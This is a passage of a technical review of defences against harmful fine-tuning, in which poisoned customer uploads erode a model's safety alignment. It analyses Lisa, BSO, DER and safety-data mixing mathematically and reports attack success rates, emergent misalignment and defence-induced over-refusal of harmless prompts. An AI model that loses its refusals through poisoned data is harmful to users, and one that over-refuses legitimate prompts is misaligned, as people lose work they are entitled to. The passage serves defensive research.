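| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 (22.4) | 78.3 (94.5) | 86.9 (20.1) |
| SafeInstruct | 5.8 (21.4) | 6.4 (94.7) | 7.2 (19.5) |
| Lisa | 1.8 (20.0) | 6.6 (95.1) | 1.2 (17.1) |
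| DER | 2.3 (20.8) | 5.9 (94.3) | 1.7 (19.5) |
| A-GEM | 16.6 (20.6) | 15.0 (94.6) | 6.8 (17.7) |
| LwF | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.3) |

A-GEM adjusts each update so that it doesn't raise the loss on stored safety examples. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's internal activity on the user data and stores no examples.

Most of the benefit came from including any safety data at all. Plain mixing cut the attack success rate from above 76% to below 8% on every task, so the more elaborate methods could lower it by only a few more points. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because Lisa also adds its penalty and DER changes the loss.

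Alssum and colleagues conclude that DER is the best method overall, although Lisa was slightly safer on two of the three tasks at 10% harmful data. DER's advantage appeared on GSM8K as the harmful share rose. At 30%, its attack success rate was 4.8%, compared with 7.1% for Lisa. LwF's rate had already reached 55.6% at 20%. On Mistral-7B with 10% harmful data, the attack success rate was 7.1% for DER and 19.5% for Lisa. On Gemma-2B, Lisa was safer, at 0.6% against 4.0%, but it solved only 21.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 32.6% for DER.

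Very little safety data was enough. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the GSM8K rate to only 3.5% for DER and 3.1% for Lisa. But both methods made the models overcautious. Models trained with Lisa refused 8.5% to 23.5% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, and models trained with DER refused 8.9% to 16.1%. After ordinary fine-tuning, models never refused more than 1.3% of these prompts.

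In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the effect of matching logits from that of training on written answers. They fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks in a row, mixing the same 500 WildJailbreak examples into each task. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it refused.

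| Training | Mistral-7B, harmful requests | Mistral-7B, refused harmless | Llama-3-8B, harmful requests | Llama-3-8B, refused harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Written answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Logits (DER) | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

DER kept each model close to where it started, so it worked well for Llama and left Mistral complying with almost half of the harmful requests. Training on written answers made Mistral far safer than it had been, but it then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. The scores on the three tasks hardly changed.

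BSO's alignment steps also train on written answers, so it probably carries a similar risk of overcaution, which the harmful score doesn't measure. One remedy is to include more harmless prompts in the alignment data. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless prompts in the 500 examples from 30% to 50%, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but its compliance rate on harmful ones rose by 1 to 6 points.

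### How much safety data, and how often

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. The researchers spread general, harmless instructions and answers evenly through the harmful training data, varying the amount from 1% to 50%.

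Mixing in more safe data always reduced misalignment, but 5% was enough to remove most of it. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on subtly harmful legal advice, 25.3% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding 5% randomly chosen safe data cut that to 2.3%. Choosing the safe examples with the largest relative gap between the loss of misaligned models and that of the aligned model, and leaving out refusals, cut it to 0.8%. However, larger amounts of randomly chosen data made more of the answers incoherent.

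The model still gave harmful legal advice when trained with interleaved data. With random interleaving, 21.2% of its answers to new legal questions were misaligned, compared with 22.7% without interleaving. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a defence that leaves the customer's narrow task intact, but it is a serious limitation for a provider worried about harmful uploads.

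*GR-SAP* (2026) uses a default share of 10% synthetic safety data, which was enough to preserve alignment in its tests. It takes equal numbers of easy and difficult safety examples where possible, because random selection would include few difficult ones.

Kaczér and colleagues and *GR-SAP* vary the amount of safety data, which also changes how often it appears. *MSSR* (2026) schedules the interval between replays separately from the share of replayed examples in a batch, but it does so for continual learning in general, not for safety. A provider could test whether BSO's long blocks are themselves a problem by keeping alignment data at 10% of the steps and comparing alignment/user splits of 100/900, 10/90 and 1/9 steps on the same poisoned upload.

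## What goes wrong when alignment gets too few steps

With equal blocks, half of all training steps go to alignment data. Huang and colleagues also tried other splits with plain BSO on the SST-2 upload containing 10% harmful data. The harmful score rose steadily as the alignment blocks got shorter.

| Step split (alignment/user) | Harmful score | Harmful examples seen in 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
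| 1000/0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| 900/100 | 37.3 | 1,000 |
| 700/300 | 42.2 | 3,000 |
| 500/500 | 46.0 | 5,000 |
| 300/700 | 46.4 | 7,000 |
| 100/900 | 48.4 | 9,000 |
| 0/1000 | 51.6 | 10,000 |

The last column counts repeats and assumes that every job runs for 20,000 steps in total.

A 1000/0 job never trains on the user data, so it keeps the aligned model's score, and a 0/1000 job is ordinary fine-tuning, so neither the first row nor the last really alternates. Huang and colleagues write that too few alignment steps can raise the harmful score by up to 17.6 points, which is the difference between these two rows. The difference between the 900/100 and 100/900 rows is 11.1 points.

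Most of that increase happens before alignment steps become the minority. The score rises by 8.7 points between 900/100 and 500/500, but by 2.4 points between 500/500 and 100/900, and that smaller rise is about one standard error. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues report 49.0 instead of 48.4 for what seems to be the same 100/900 setting, so small gaps don't mean much.

The drawback of short alignment blocks is clearer with 5% harmful data, where BSO scored 41.7 with a 500/500 split and 46.0 with 100/900, compared with 49.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the 100/900 scores at 5%, 10% and 20% harmful data (46.0, 49.0 and 50.7) are identical to the 500/500 scores at 10%, 20% and 40%. The accuracies differ, so this may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error.

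Lower exposure to harmful examples may explain some of the pattern, but again probably not all. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 uploaded examples, 100 of them harmful, gave a score of 44.7 after about 2,000 harmful examples, counting repeats. The 700/300 model would have trained on about 3,000, yet its score was lower, at 42.2.

### Why a provider wants few alignment steps anyway

A split of 900 alignment steps to 100 user steps gives the best protection of any split that includes user data, but it greatly lengthens training. If the alignment steps are added to the customer's 20,000 user steps, this split makes the job ten times as long, whereas a 100/900 split makes it a ninth longer.

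The provider could keep the total at 20,000 steps instead, but then a 900/100 split leaves only 2,000 steps for the customer's task, or two passes through 5,000 examples. Two passes may be enough to learn to label film reviews, but accuracy on harder tasks could suffer. Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy for plain BSO at the different splits, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the task a 900/100 model learns.

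### Three measurements and a conjecture

To find out why short alignment blocks protect less, Huang and colleagues tracked three quantities during training.

The loss on the alignment data rose sharply during fine-tuning when the alignment blocks were short, and stayed lowest with the 900/100 split.

Huang and colleagues also measured the norm (length) of the summed gradient, $\lVert \nabla f(w) + \nabla h(w) \rVert$. The norm is zero at a stationary point of $f + h$, where a small change in the weights no longer reduces the sum. It fell almost to zero with a 900/100 split but not with the other splits. They call this failure convergence instability.

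The third quantity was drift, the distance in weight space between consecutive switching checkpoints, which are the weights at the moments when training changes dataset. Huang and colleagues added up the distances for the two blocks in a cycle. Drift was also smallest with the 900/100 split.

Huang and colleagues suggest that excess drift could cause the failure. If the weights move far during a block, they may end up somewhere that suits only the dataset used in that block. Smaller moves keep them near weights that also suit the other dataset. Huang and colleagues introduce this explanation as a conjecture, but by the end of the paper they treat it as the reason for the failure.

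The evidence is a correlation across a handful of runs. Changing the split of steps between alignment data and user data changes both how far the weights move and how much each dataset influences training, and these measurements can't separate the two effects.

Other evidence shows that distance is a poor guide to harm. Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples while keeping it close to its aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, its harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while its distance from the aligned weights went from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on a harmless task moved the weights more than twice as far. Lu and colleagues measured distance from a fixed starting point, not between checkpoints, so their result doesn't refute the drift hypothesis, but it does show that small movements can make a model much more harmful.

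### A simpler explanation: the steps act as weights

Each cycle moves the weights roughly downhill on $K_1 f + K_2 h$, so unequal numbers of alignment and user-data steps change the objective. With a 100/900 split, this sum has the same minimum as $f + 9h$, so the user data counts nine times as much as the alignment data. Training could then converge and still produce an unsafe model, because it minimizes a different objective.

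Researchers in federated learning know this problem well. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages the copies. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) warns that devices that take more steps implicitly get more weight. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, proved this for simple quadratic losses. If device $i$ has its own best point $e_i$ and takes $\tau_i$ steps per round, then with a small enough learning rate the averaged model converges to

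$$\frac{\sum_i \tau_i e_i}{\sum_i \tau_i},$$

which is the average of the best points, weighted by steps. Their devices train in parallel, whereas BSO trains on one dataset after the other, but the same thing happens in BSO.

### A model with one parameter

Take a model with a single weight $w$ and the losses

$$f(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad h(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2.$$

The alignment loss $f$ is lowest at 0, the user loss $h$ at 1, and their sum at 0.5. The optimiser is plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta = 0.001$.

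The gradient of $f$ is $w$, so each alignment step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta = 0.999$, and an alignment block multiplies it by $a = 0.999^{K_1}$. Each user step multiplies the distance from $w$ to 1 by 0.999, and a user block multiplies that distance by $b = 0.999^{K_2}$.

After enough cycles, every cycle repeats the one before. Let $v$ be the value of $w$ at the end of an alignment block and $u$ the value at the end of a user block. Then

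$$v = a\,u, \qquad 1 - u = b\,(1 - v).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$u = \frac{1-b}{1-ab}.$$

For a 500/500 split, $a = b = 0.606$, so $u = 0.394/0.632 = 0.62$ and $v = 0.38$. For a 100/900 split, $a = 0.905$ and $b = 0.406$, so $u = 0.594/0.632 = 0.94$ and $v = 0.85$.

| Split | End of alignment block | End of user block | Movement per block | Alignment loss at the end | Size of the gradient of $f+h$ at the end |
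|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900/100 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 500/500 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 100/900 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

With 100/900, $w$ ends a user block much further from the alignment optimum than with 500/500. This is because user data gets more weight, and $100f + 900h$ is lowest at $w = 0.9$. The final 0.04 comes from stopping at the end of a user block. Larger movements between checkpoints can't be the cause, since each block moves $w$ only about a third as far as with 500/500.

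Shorter blocks confirm this. With a 10/90 split, each block moves $w$ by only 0.009, but $w$ is still 0.90 at the end of the user block. Drift almost disappears, but the model is nearly as far from the alignment optimum as before.

Reweighting alone can therefore produce the failure. The example doesn't prove that it did so in Llama2-7B, which has far more parameters and which Huang and colleagues trained with AdamW. The example uses a learning rate of 0.001 for convenience, not to match theirs.

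### What the gradient measurement can tell us

The example also shows why a large gradient of $f + h$ is weak evidence of instability. With a 100/900 split, $w$ settles into a regular cycle, but the gradient of $f + h$ at the end of each cycle stays at 0.88. Training with unequal blocks doesn't minimise $f + h$, so the norm of this gradient doesn't fall to zero.

On the way to that cycle, the gradient norm also follows a pattern similar to the one Huang and colleagues saw in plain BSO, where it dropped at first and then started to increase. Suppose that $w$ starts at 0, like a model that has just finished alignment. The gradient of $f + h$ then has size 1. It falls to 0.19 after one 100/900 cycle, because $w$ has moved close to 0.5, then rises to 0.62 after the second cycle and 0.78 after the third, as $w$ continues towards 0.94. In this example, the gradient grows because training passes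 the minimum of $f + h$ on its way to the minimum of a different function, not because training is unstable.

The 900/100 measurements fit the example less well. Once the example has settled, a 900/100 split has the same drift as 100/900, whereas Huang and colleagues found the least drift with 900/100. The example does reproduce their result early in training. Starting from $w = 0$, the first user block moves $w$ by 0.10 with a 900/100 split, 0.39 with 500/500 and 0.59 with 100/900. A real job of 20 cycles may never settle, which would explain the mismatch.

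The gradient norm is harder to explain. In the example it is 0.70 for a 900/100 split, but Huang and colleagues measured almost zero. At the minimum of $9f + h$, the gradient of $h$ is $-9$ times the gradient of $f$, so their sum is zero only if both gradients are zero. If that happened in the real model, training had found parameters that suited both datasets. Those parameters would be a stationary point however the two losses were weighted, so reweighting wouldn't explain why the other splits failed to reach them.

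One model could suit both datasets. The film reviews don't conflict with refusals, and a large model could in principle memorise harmful answers to some prompts while refusing others. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, studied a simpler case. They trained a linear classifier on several tasks in a repeating cycle, with a fixed number of steps on each. When one classifier could fit all the tasks, forgetting shrank to zero as the cycles continued. The more compatible the datasets are in this way, the less the weighting matters in the long run, although it can still matter in a job that ends after 20 cycles.

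The near-zero norm is the best evidence that something besides reweighting was involved, but it isn't decisive. The 900/100 model's harmful score still rose from 33.9 to 37.3, which suggests that the harmful examples had some effect.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would change the drift and the weighting separately. The provider could keep the 100/900 split but multiply the alignment loss by nine, which restores equal weights. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate for the alignment steps by nine. The next table shows the results of this change and of using shorter blocks in the one-parameter example.

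| Job | End of user block | Movement per block |
|---|---|---|
| 100/900 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 10/90 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 100/900, alignment learning rate × 9 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

If drift is the problem, a 10/90 split should be much safer than 100/900, and raising the alignment learning rate should not help, because the weights would move further in each block. If the weighting is the problem, the 10/90 split should help only a little, and the higher alignment learning rate should help a lot. Lowering the learning rate on user data would be a worse test of which explanation is right, because it would both restore the balance and reduce drift, so either explanation would predict an improvement.

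With AdamW, the provider should change the learning rate rather than rescale the loss, because the optimiser's own scaling mostly cancels the effect of rescaling. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that scaling one task's gradients does nothing if each task has its own Adam optimiser, and *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) confirmed this in a small two-task experiment.

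With BSO's shared optimiser, multiplying the alignment loss by nine would have some effect, but the large alignment gradients would also shrink the steps on user data after the switch. Raising only the learning rate is also flawed because momentum from one dataset carries over into the first steps on the other. The cleanest design gives each dataset its own AdamW optimiser and raises the alignment learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00009, still far below the 0.001 used in the original alignment stage. This design needs a control run with separate optimisers and equal learning rates, because separating the optimisers could itself change the harmful score.

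The test would need more precision than the original experiment, because the 2.4-point gap between 500/500 and 100/900 is too small to study with 1,000 test prompts. Using 4,000 prompts would halve the standard error of a difference to about 1.1 points, and repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much results vary between training runs.

If the weighting explains most of the failure, a provider can get much of the protection of a 500/500 split by raising one learning rate, without adding steps. Huang and colleagues didn't try this. They kept the 100/900 split and tried to reduce the drift directly with Lisa's proximal term.

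## How the proximal term limits drift

Lisa is BSO with a penalty added to the loss in both states. The penalty grows with the distance between the current weights and the weights at the last switch, so the weights tend to move less in each block. Huang and colleagues call the method "lazy" for this reason.

### The two subproblems

Let $w_t$ be the weights at the end of the last user block, and $\tilde w_{t+1}$ the weights at the end of the alignment block that follows. The alignment state looks for

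$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2,$$

and the user state then looks for

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\arg\min$ means the weights that make the expression smallest, and $\rho$ is the proximal strength. In practice the trainer takes $K_1$ or $K_2$ steps towards those weights and stops, whether or not it has reached them.

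Each state starts from the weights where the other state ended, and the proximal term penalizes moving away from them. The alignment block therefore has to restore refusals while staying close to a model just trained on the customer's task, and the user block has to learn that task while staying close to a model just trained on refusals.

```
start from the aligned model, with a new LoRA adapter w
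checkpoint = copy of w
repeat for T cycles:
    repeat K1 times:
        draw a batch of alignment data
        g = gradient of the alignment loss + ρ (w − checkpoint)
        update w using g
    checkpoint = copy of w
    repeat K2 times:
        draw a batch of user data
        g = gradient of the user loss + ρ (w − checkpoint)
        update w using g
    checkpoint = copy of w
deploy the model with the adapter
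```

The trainer has to store one more copy of the trainable weights than it would with BSO, and it overwrites this copy at every switch. With LoRA, the copy is small. For example, a rank-8 adapter on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers has 4.2 million numbers, which take up about 17 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

In the first cycle, the alignment block barely moves the weights, so the checkpoint for the user block is almost identical to the original aligned model. Later checkpoints keep any changes from earlier user blocks that the alignment blocks didn't undo.

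### A pull that grows with distance

The gradient of the penalty is $\rho(w - \text{checkpoint})$. (The factor of one half in the loss cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square.) In the user state, the full gradient is therefore

$$\nabla h(w) + \rho\,(w - \tilde w_{t+1}).$$

At the first step of a block, the weights are at the checkpoint, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the model learns from the user data as fast as it would in BSO. As the weights move away, the penalty pulls them back in proportion to their distance from the checkpoint. If the block is long enough, the weights stop where the penalty's gradient cancels the gradient of the user-data loss, at a distance of $\lVert\nabla h\rVert/\rho$.

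The proximal term penalises a given movement of the weights by the same amount whether the model is learning from film reviews or from harmful answers. It can therefore favour safety only if the customer's task needs less movement than the harmful behaviour does, or if the alignment blocks correct the harmful part.

The effect of $\rho$ depends on the optimiser. Huang and colleagues use $\rho = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.00001 by default. With plain gradient descent, each penalty step at these settings would multiply the distance from the checkpoint by 0.99999, so 900 steps would reduce that distance by less than 1%.

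AdamW changes this because its scaling lets each trainable number move by about 0.00001 per step even if its gradient is tiny. Suppose the user loss has a gradient of 0.0005 for one number in the adapter. After about 50 steps in the same direction, the number has moved by 0.0005, and at $\rho = 1$ the proximal term's pull already matches that gradient.

With AdamW, the effect of a given $\rho$ depends mainly on how large the loss gradients are. These vary with the model, the adapter and the data, so a value that works for one fine-tuning job may be too low or too high for another.

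### The one-parameter example with a penalty

The one-parameter example, with alignment optimum 0, user optimum 1 and plain gradient descent, shows what the penalty does to a 100/900 split. In the alignment state each step now multiplies the distance to the subproblem's solution by $1 - \eta(1+\rho)$, so after $K_1$ steps

$$v = (1-A)\,u, \qquad A = \frac{1 - (1-\eta(1+\rho))^{K_1}}{1+\rho}.$$

As before, $u$ is the value of $w$ at the end of a user block and $v$ the value at the end of an alignment block. The user block gives $1-u = (1-B)(1-v)$, where $B$ is the same expression with $K_2$ in place of $K_1$. Once the cycle repeats itself,

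$$u = \frac{B}{A + B - AB}.$$

For $\rho = 1$, $A = 0.091$ and $B = 0.418$, which gives $u = 0.89$. For $\rho = 10$, $A = 0.061$ and $B = 0.091$, which gives $u = 0.62$. The last column of the table shows the value of $w$ after only 20 cycles, the length of a 20,000-step job, if $w$ starts at the aligned value of 0.

| ρ | End of alignment block | End of user block | Movement per block | Size of the gradient of $f+h$ at the end | End of user block, cycle 20 |
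|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.16 |

A stronger penalty brings the settled model closer to 0.5, the minimum of $f + h$, even though the user data still gets nine steps for every alignment step. But it also slows training. At $\rho = 100$ the settled value is almost exactly 0.5, but after 20 cycles $w$ has reached only 0.16. A provider who tested the model at that point would find it very safe, mostly because it had learned little from the user data.

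In Huang and colleagues' measurements on Llama2-7B, with larger values of $\rho$, the weights drifted less between checkpoints, the alignment loss rose less, and the norm of the summed gradient fell towards zero instead of rising again as it did in plain BSO.

### Why the split matters less

Under the penalty, extra steps in a block have less and less effect. Each step shrinks the existing distance from the checkpoint by a factor of $1-\eta\rho$ before adding its own contribution, so the effect of early steps fades as the block goes on. Wang and colleagues, in their analysis of federated learning, worked out how much a device's steps count in total under this kind of penalty. In Lisa's notation, a block of $K$ steps has the weight of

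$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\rho)^K}{\eta\rho}$$

ordinary steps. This is close to $K$ when the penalty is weak, and it can never exceed $1/(\eta\rho)$ however long the block runs. With the example's learning rate of 0.001, the two blocks of a 100/900 split count as follows.

| ρ | Weight of 100 alignment steps | Weight of 900 user steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 95 | 594 | 6.2 |
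| 10 | 63 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

At $\rho = 10$, the user block nearly solves its subproblem in a few hundred steps, and the remaining steps have almost no effect. The alignment block gets about two thirds of the way to its own solution in its 100 steps. The example settles almost exactly at 0.61, the minimum of a loss that weights user data 1.6 times as heavily as alignment data.

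Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger penalty reduces but does not eliminate the bias towards devices that take more steps, and that a larger penalty also slows convergence. When they simulated 30 devices with quadratic losses and different numbers of steps, a penalty of 1 brought the result only slightly closer to the true optimum.

Lisa's better results don't show whether plain BSO fails because of drift or because of the unequal weighting of the two datasets. The proximal penalty limits drift, but it also evens out the two datasets' influence, so it should help even if drift is harmless and the unequal weighting causes all the damage.

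### A moving anchor and a fixed one

Lisa updates the checkpoint that anchors training twice per cycle. A simpler defence would train only on user data and keep the original aligned model as the anchor throughout. The two methods behave very differently over a long job.

A fixed anchor limits the total distance from the aligned model. In the one-parameter example, $w$ settles at $1/(1+\rho)$. With a moving anchor, the limit applies only within each block, and the next block can start where the last one stopped. Without alignment blocks to pull the model back, the penalty would only delay its eventual arrival at the user optimum.

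The next table shows the value of $w$ after 20,000 steps, starting from the aligned value of 0. In the moving-anchor run without alignment data, the trainer resets the checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| Training | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| User data only, fixed anchor | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| User data only, moving anchor | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Lisa, 100/900 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

A moving anchor lets the model drift as far as the customer's task requires, given enough cycles, but the alignment blocks are then necessary to protect it. A fixed anchor protects the model without any alignment data, but permanently limits what it can learn.

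Huang and colleagues compared Lisa with a penalty anchored to a fixed point, which they label EWC. They describe it as the unweighted squared distance from the aligned model, $\lVert w - w_{\text{align}}\rVert^2$. The original elastic weight consolidation multiplies each parameter's squared change by an estimate of how much that parameter matters to the old task, so parameters that matter little can change freely.

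Its accuracy on SST-2 averaged 18.23% over uploads with 0% to 30% harmful data, compared with 94.75% for Lisa. Guessing would get about half the labels right, so 18% means that the model usually failed to give a valid label. Accuracy was 45.18% with a clean upload and dropped to 13.88% when 5% of the upload was harmful.

An overly strong penalty would explain the low accuracy but not the rise in harmful score, since it should have kept the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning. The score rose from 33.9 to 38.3 on clean data and to 41.8 with 10% harmful data. The model moved far enough to become less safe without learning to label reviews, which is strange for a fixed anchor. The result is also weak evidence about the original EWC, which would have constrained the parameters unequally.

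A provider using LoRA has another fixed anchor that needs no stored checkpoint. Weight decay, an option in AdamW, pulls the adapter towards zero, which pulls the model back towards its aligned starting point.

### What each half of Lisa contributes

Huang and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to find out what each part does. They tested BSO without the penalty and the penalty without BSO, again on SST-2. The table gives averages over five harmful ratios from 0% to 30%.

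| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| BSO alone | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Penalty alone | 32.46 | 87.02 |
| BSO and penalty (Lisa) | 39.58 | 94.75 |

The penalty alone produced by far the safest models. Its harmful score rose only from 31.4 on clean data to 34.1 with 30% harmful data, and even the worst of these models was about as safe as the aligned model before fine-tuning. Lisa's score rose from 34.9 to 43.6 over the same range.

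Adding alignment blocks to the penalty therefore made the model less safe, by 7.1 points on average, and more accurate, by 7.7 points. This is probably because the combined method lets the weights move further, since rehearsing refusals is unlikely to have directly taught the model to give harmful answers or classify film reviews. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty alone keeps the model near its starting point, which suggests that the anchor was fixed. If so, the ablation removed both the alignment data and the moving checkpoint.

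The one-parameter example is consistent with this reading. At $\rho = 1$, $w$ ends at 0.50 with a fixed anchor, 0.89 with Lisa, 0.94 with BSO and 1 with ordinary fine-tuning, and the harmful scores follow the same order. With a moving anchor, the penalty-only run would end at 1.00 in this example, which is less safe than Lisa, although a model with seven billion parameters might not drift that far within one job.

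The penalty-only run with a fixed anchor uses the same method as the EWC baseline, but it reached 87.02% accuracy while EWC reached only 18.23%. It was also safer by more than ten points. The two runs may have used different penalty strengths or differed in some other training detail. The penalty-only result shows that limiting movement does not have to severely reduce accuracy, so the EWC result is poor evidence against fixed anchors in general.

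Part of Lisa's safety therefore comes from limiting how far the weights move. The proximal penalty alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 15.8 points, compared with 2.2 points for BSO alone. The alignment steps are mainly associated with recovered accuracy.

Huang and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much the alignment data helps once the penalty is in place. The penalty-only model mislabelled about 67 more reviews than Lisa out of 872, which many customers would not accept. But a provider could weaken the penalty until the model matched Lisa's 94.75% accuracy, then compare harmful scores. If the penalty-only model still scored below Lisa's 39.58, the provider could drop the alignment data and the switching. If it scored well above that, the alignment blocks would be making the model safer at the same accuracy.

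Ordinary fine-tuning with fewer steps or a lower learning rate would be another useful control, because it also limits movement and needs no new code.

### Where the idea comes from

Alternating between two objectives with a squared-distance penalty is an established technique in optimisation. Attouch, Bolte and colleagues (2008), in *Proximal alternating minimization and projection methods for nonconvex problems*, studied how to minimise the sum of two functions by giving each function its own copy of the variable:

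$$L_\rho(x,y) = f(x) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 + g(y).$$

The middle term pulls the copies $x$ and $y$ together but doesn't force them to become identical. If $g$ is the user loss, then minimising over $x$ with $y$ fixed is exactly Lisa's alignment state, and minimising over $y$ with $x$ fixed is its user state. Lisa can therefore be seen as training two models, one for refusals and one for the customer's task, and the provider deploys the second.

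The algorithm that Attouch and colleagues analyse also includes a "cost to move", which penalises each copy's distance from its own previous value. Lisa omits this term, so it penalises its alignment state's distance from the last user checkpoint but not from the last alignment checkpoint. Huang and colleagues cite the earlier paper for a mathematical property that they use in their convergence proof, not as the source of their algorithm.

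They do mention federated learning as a field that already used proximal terms against drift. The best-known example is FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, designed for devices with different data and different computing speeds. Device $k$ trains on

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t\rVert^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on its own data and $w^t$ is the model the server sent at the start of the round. The server then averages the results and sends out a new model, so the anchor moves every round, as it does in Lisa. The main difference is that the devices all start from the same anchor and train in parallel, whereas Lisa's two states take turns and never average.

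Much like Huang and colleagues, Li and colleagues wanted to restrain devices that take too many steps, without tuning the number of steps by hand. On their most heterogeneous tests, their method, FedProx, raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average over the standard method, FedAvg. Some of that gain came from a second change, though, which was to use the work of slow devices that FedAvg discarded.

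They also found that the penalty can slow training when the devices have similar data, and suggested lowering it as long as the loss keeps falling. A fine-tuning provider should be careful with that advice, because the loss on a poisoned upload also falls as the model learns the harmful examples.

Later work on federated learning looked for ways to avoid a heavy penalty. *Stabilized Proximal-Point Methods for Federated Optimization* (2024) points out that FedProx needs a large penalty to guarantee convergence, which slows progress, and that the penalty must be larger when devices differ more. The alternative method DANE adds a correction to each device's loss, based on the difference between the average gradient of all devices and the device's own gradient at the start of the round. The correction steers the device towards the shared optimum, so DANE relies less on the penalty.

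Lisa has no such correction, but a provider could add one. At the start of each user block, the trainer would compute the gradient of the alignment loss once, over a large sample, and add it to every step in that block. In alignment blocks, it would add the gradient of the user loss in the same way. In the one-parameter example, a model at 0.5 would stay there for any split and any $\rho$, because the two gradients cancel at that point. If the upload were poisoned, the correction would also add the gradient from the harmful examples to the alignment steps, so a cautious provider might apply it only to the user blocks.

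## What the convergence proof guarantees

Huang and colleagues support the proximal term with a theorem. If $\rho$ is large enough, the two switching checkpoints stop changing from one cycle to the next, and the alignment gradient at one checkpoint cancels the user gradient at the other. This shows that a large enough $\rho$ is sufficient for Lisa to converge, but not that it is necessary, as they conclude. The theorem also assumes that Lisa solves both of its subproblems exactly, which a real training job doesn't do.

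### The theorem

As before, $\tilde w_t$ is the checkpoint after an alignment block and $w_t$ the checkpoint after a user block. The proof tracks a potential function, a single number for each pair of checkpoints:

$$D(\tilde w, w) = f(\tilde w) + h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \tilde w - w\rVert^2.$$

This is the two-copy function that Attouch and colleagues studied, and each state minimises it over its own checkpoint.

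Both losses must have a lower limit and no sudden jumps, which is true of the $-\log p$ loss. They must also be $L$-smooth, meaning that

$$\lVert \nabla f(w) - \nabla f(w')\rVert \le L\,\lVert w - w'\rVert$$

for any two sets of weights, and likewise for $h$. The constant $L$ caps how sharply the loss can curve. In the one-parameter example, the gradient of $f$ is $w$ and the gradient of $h$ is $w-1$, so $L = 1$.

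The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) property is an assumption about how flat $D$ can be near a limit point. If $D^*$ is the value at that point, then at nearby points with slightly higher values

$$\lVert \nabla D\rVert \ge \frac{(D - D^*)^{\theta}}{c\,(1-\theta)}$$

for some $c > 0$ and some $\theta$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The gradient can't almost vanish while $D$ still has far to fall. For instance, $x^2$ has $\theta = 1/2$ at its minimum, and the flatter function $x^4$ has $\theta = 3/4$. Łojasiewicz proved the property in 1963 for all real-analytic functions, which are functions that a power series describes near every point. Llama 2 consists of operations of this kind, so this assumption is the least worrying one.

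Finally, the checkpoints must keep returning close to some fixed pair of weights. They do if the weights stay bounded, but the $-\log p$ loss doesn't guarantee that, because larger weights can sometimes keep lowering the loss. If the checkpoints don't keep returning, the weights go to infinity, as Attouch and colleagues state in their theorem.

Under these assumptions, if $\rho > L$, the length of the gradient sum $\nabla f(\tilde w_T) + \nabla h(w_T)$ goes to zero as the number of cycles $T$ grows, at a rate that depends on $\theta$.

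| θ | Shape of D near the limit | Bound on the gradient sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a sharp corner | zero after finitely many cycles |
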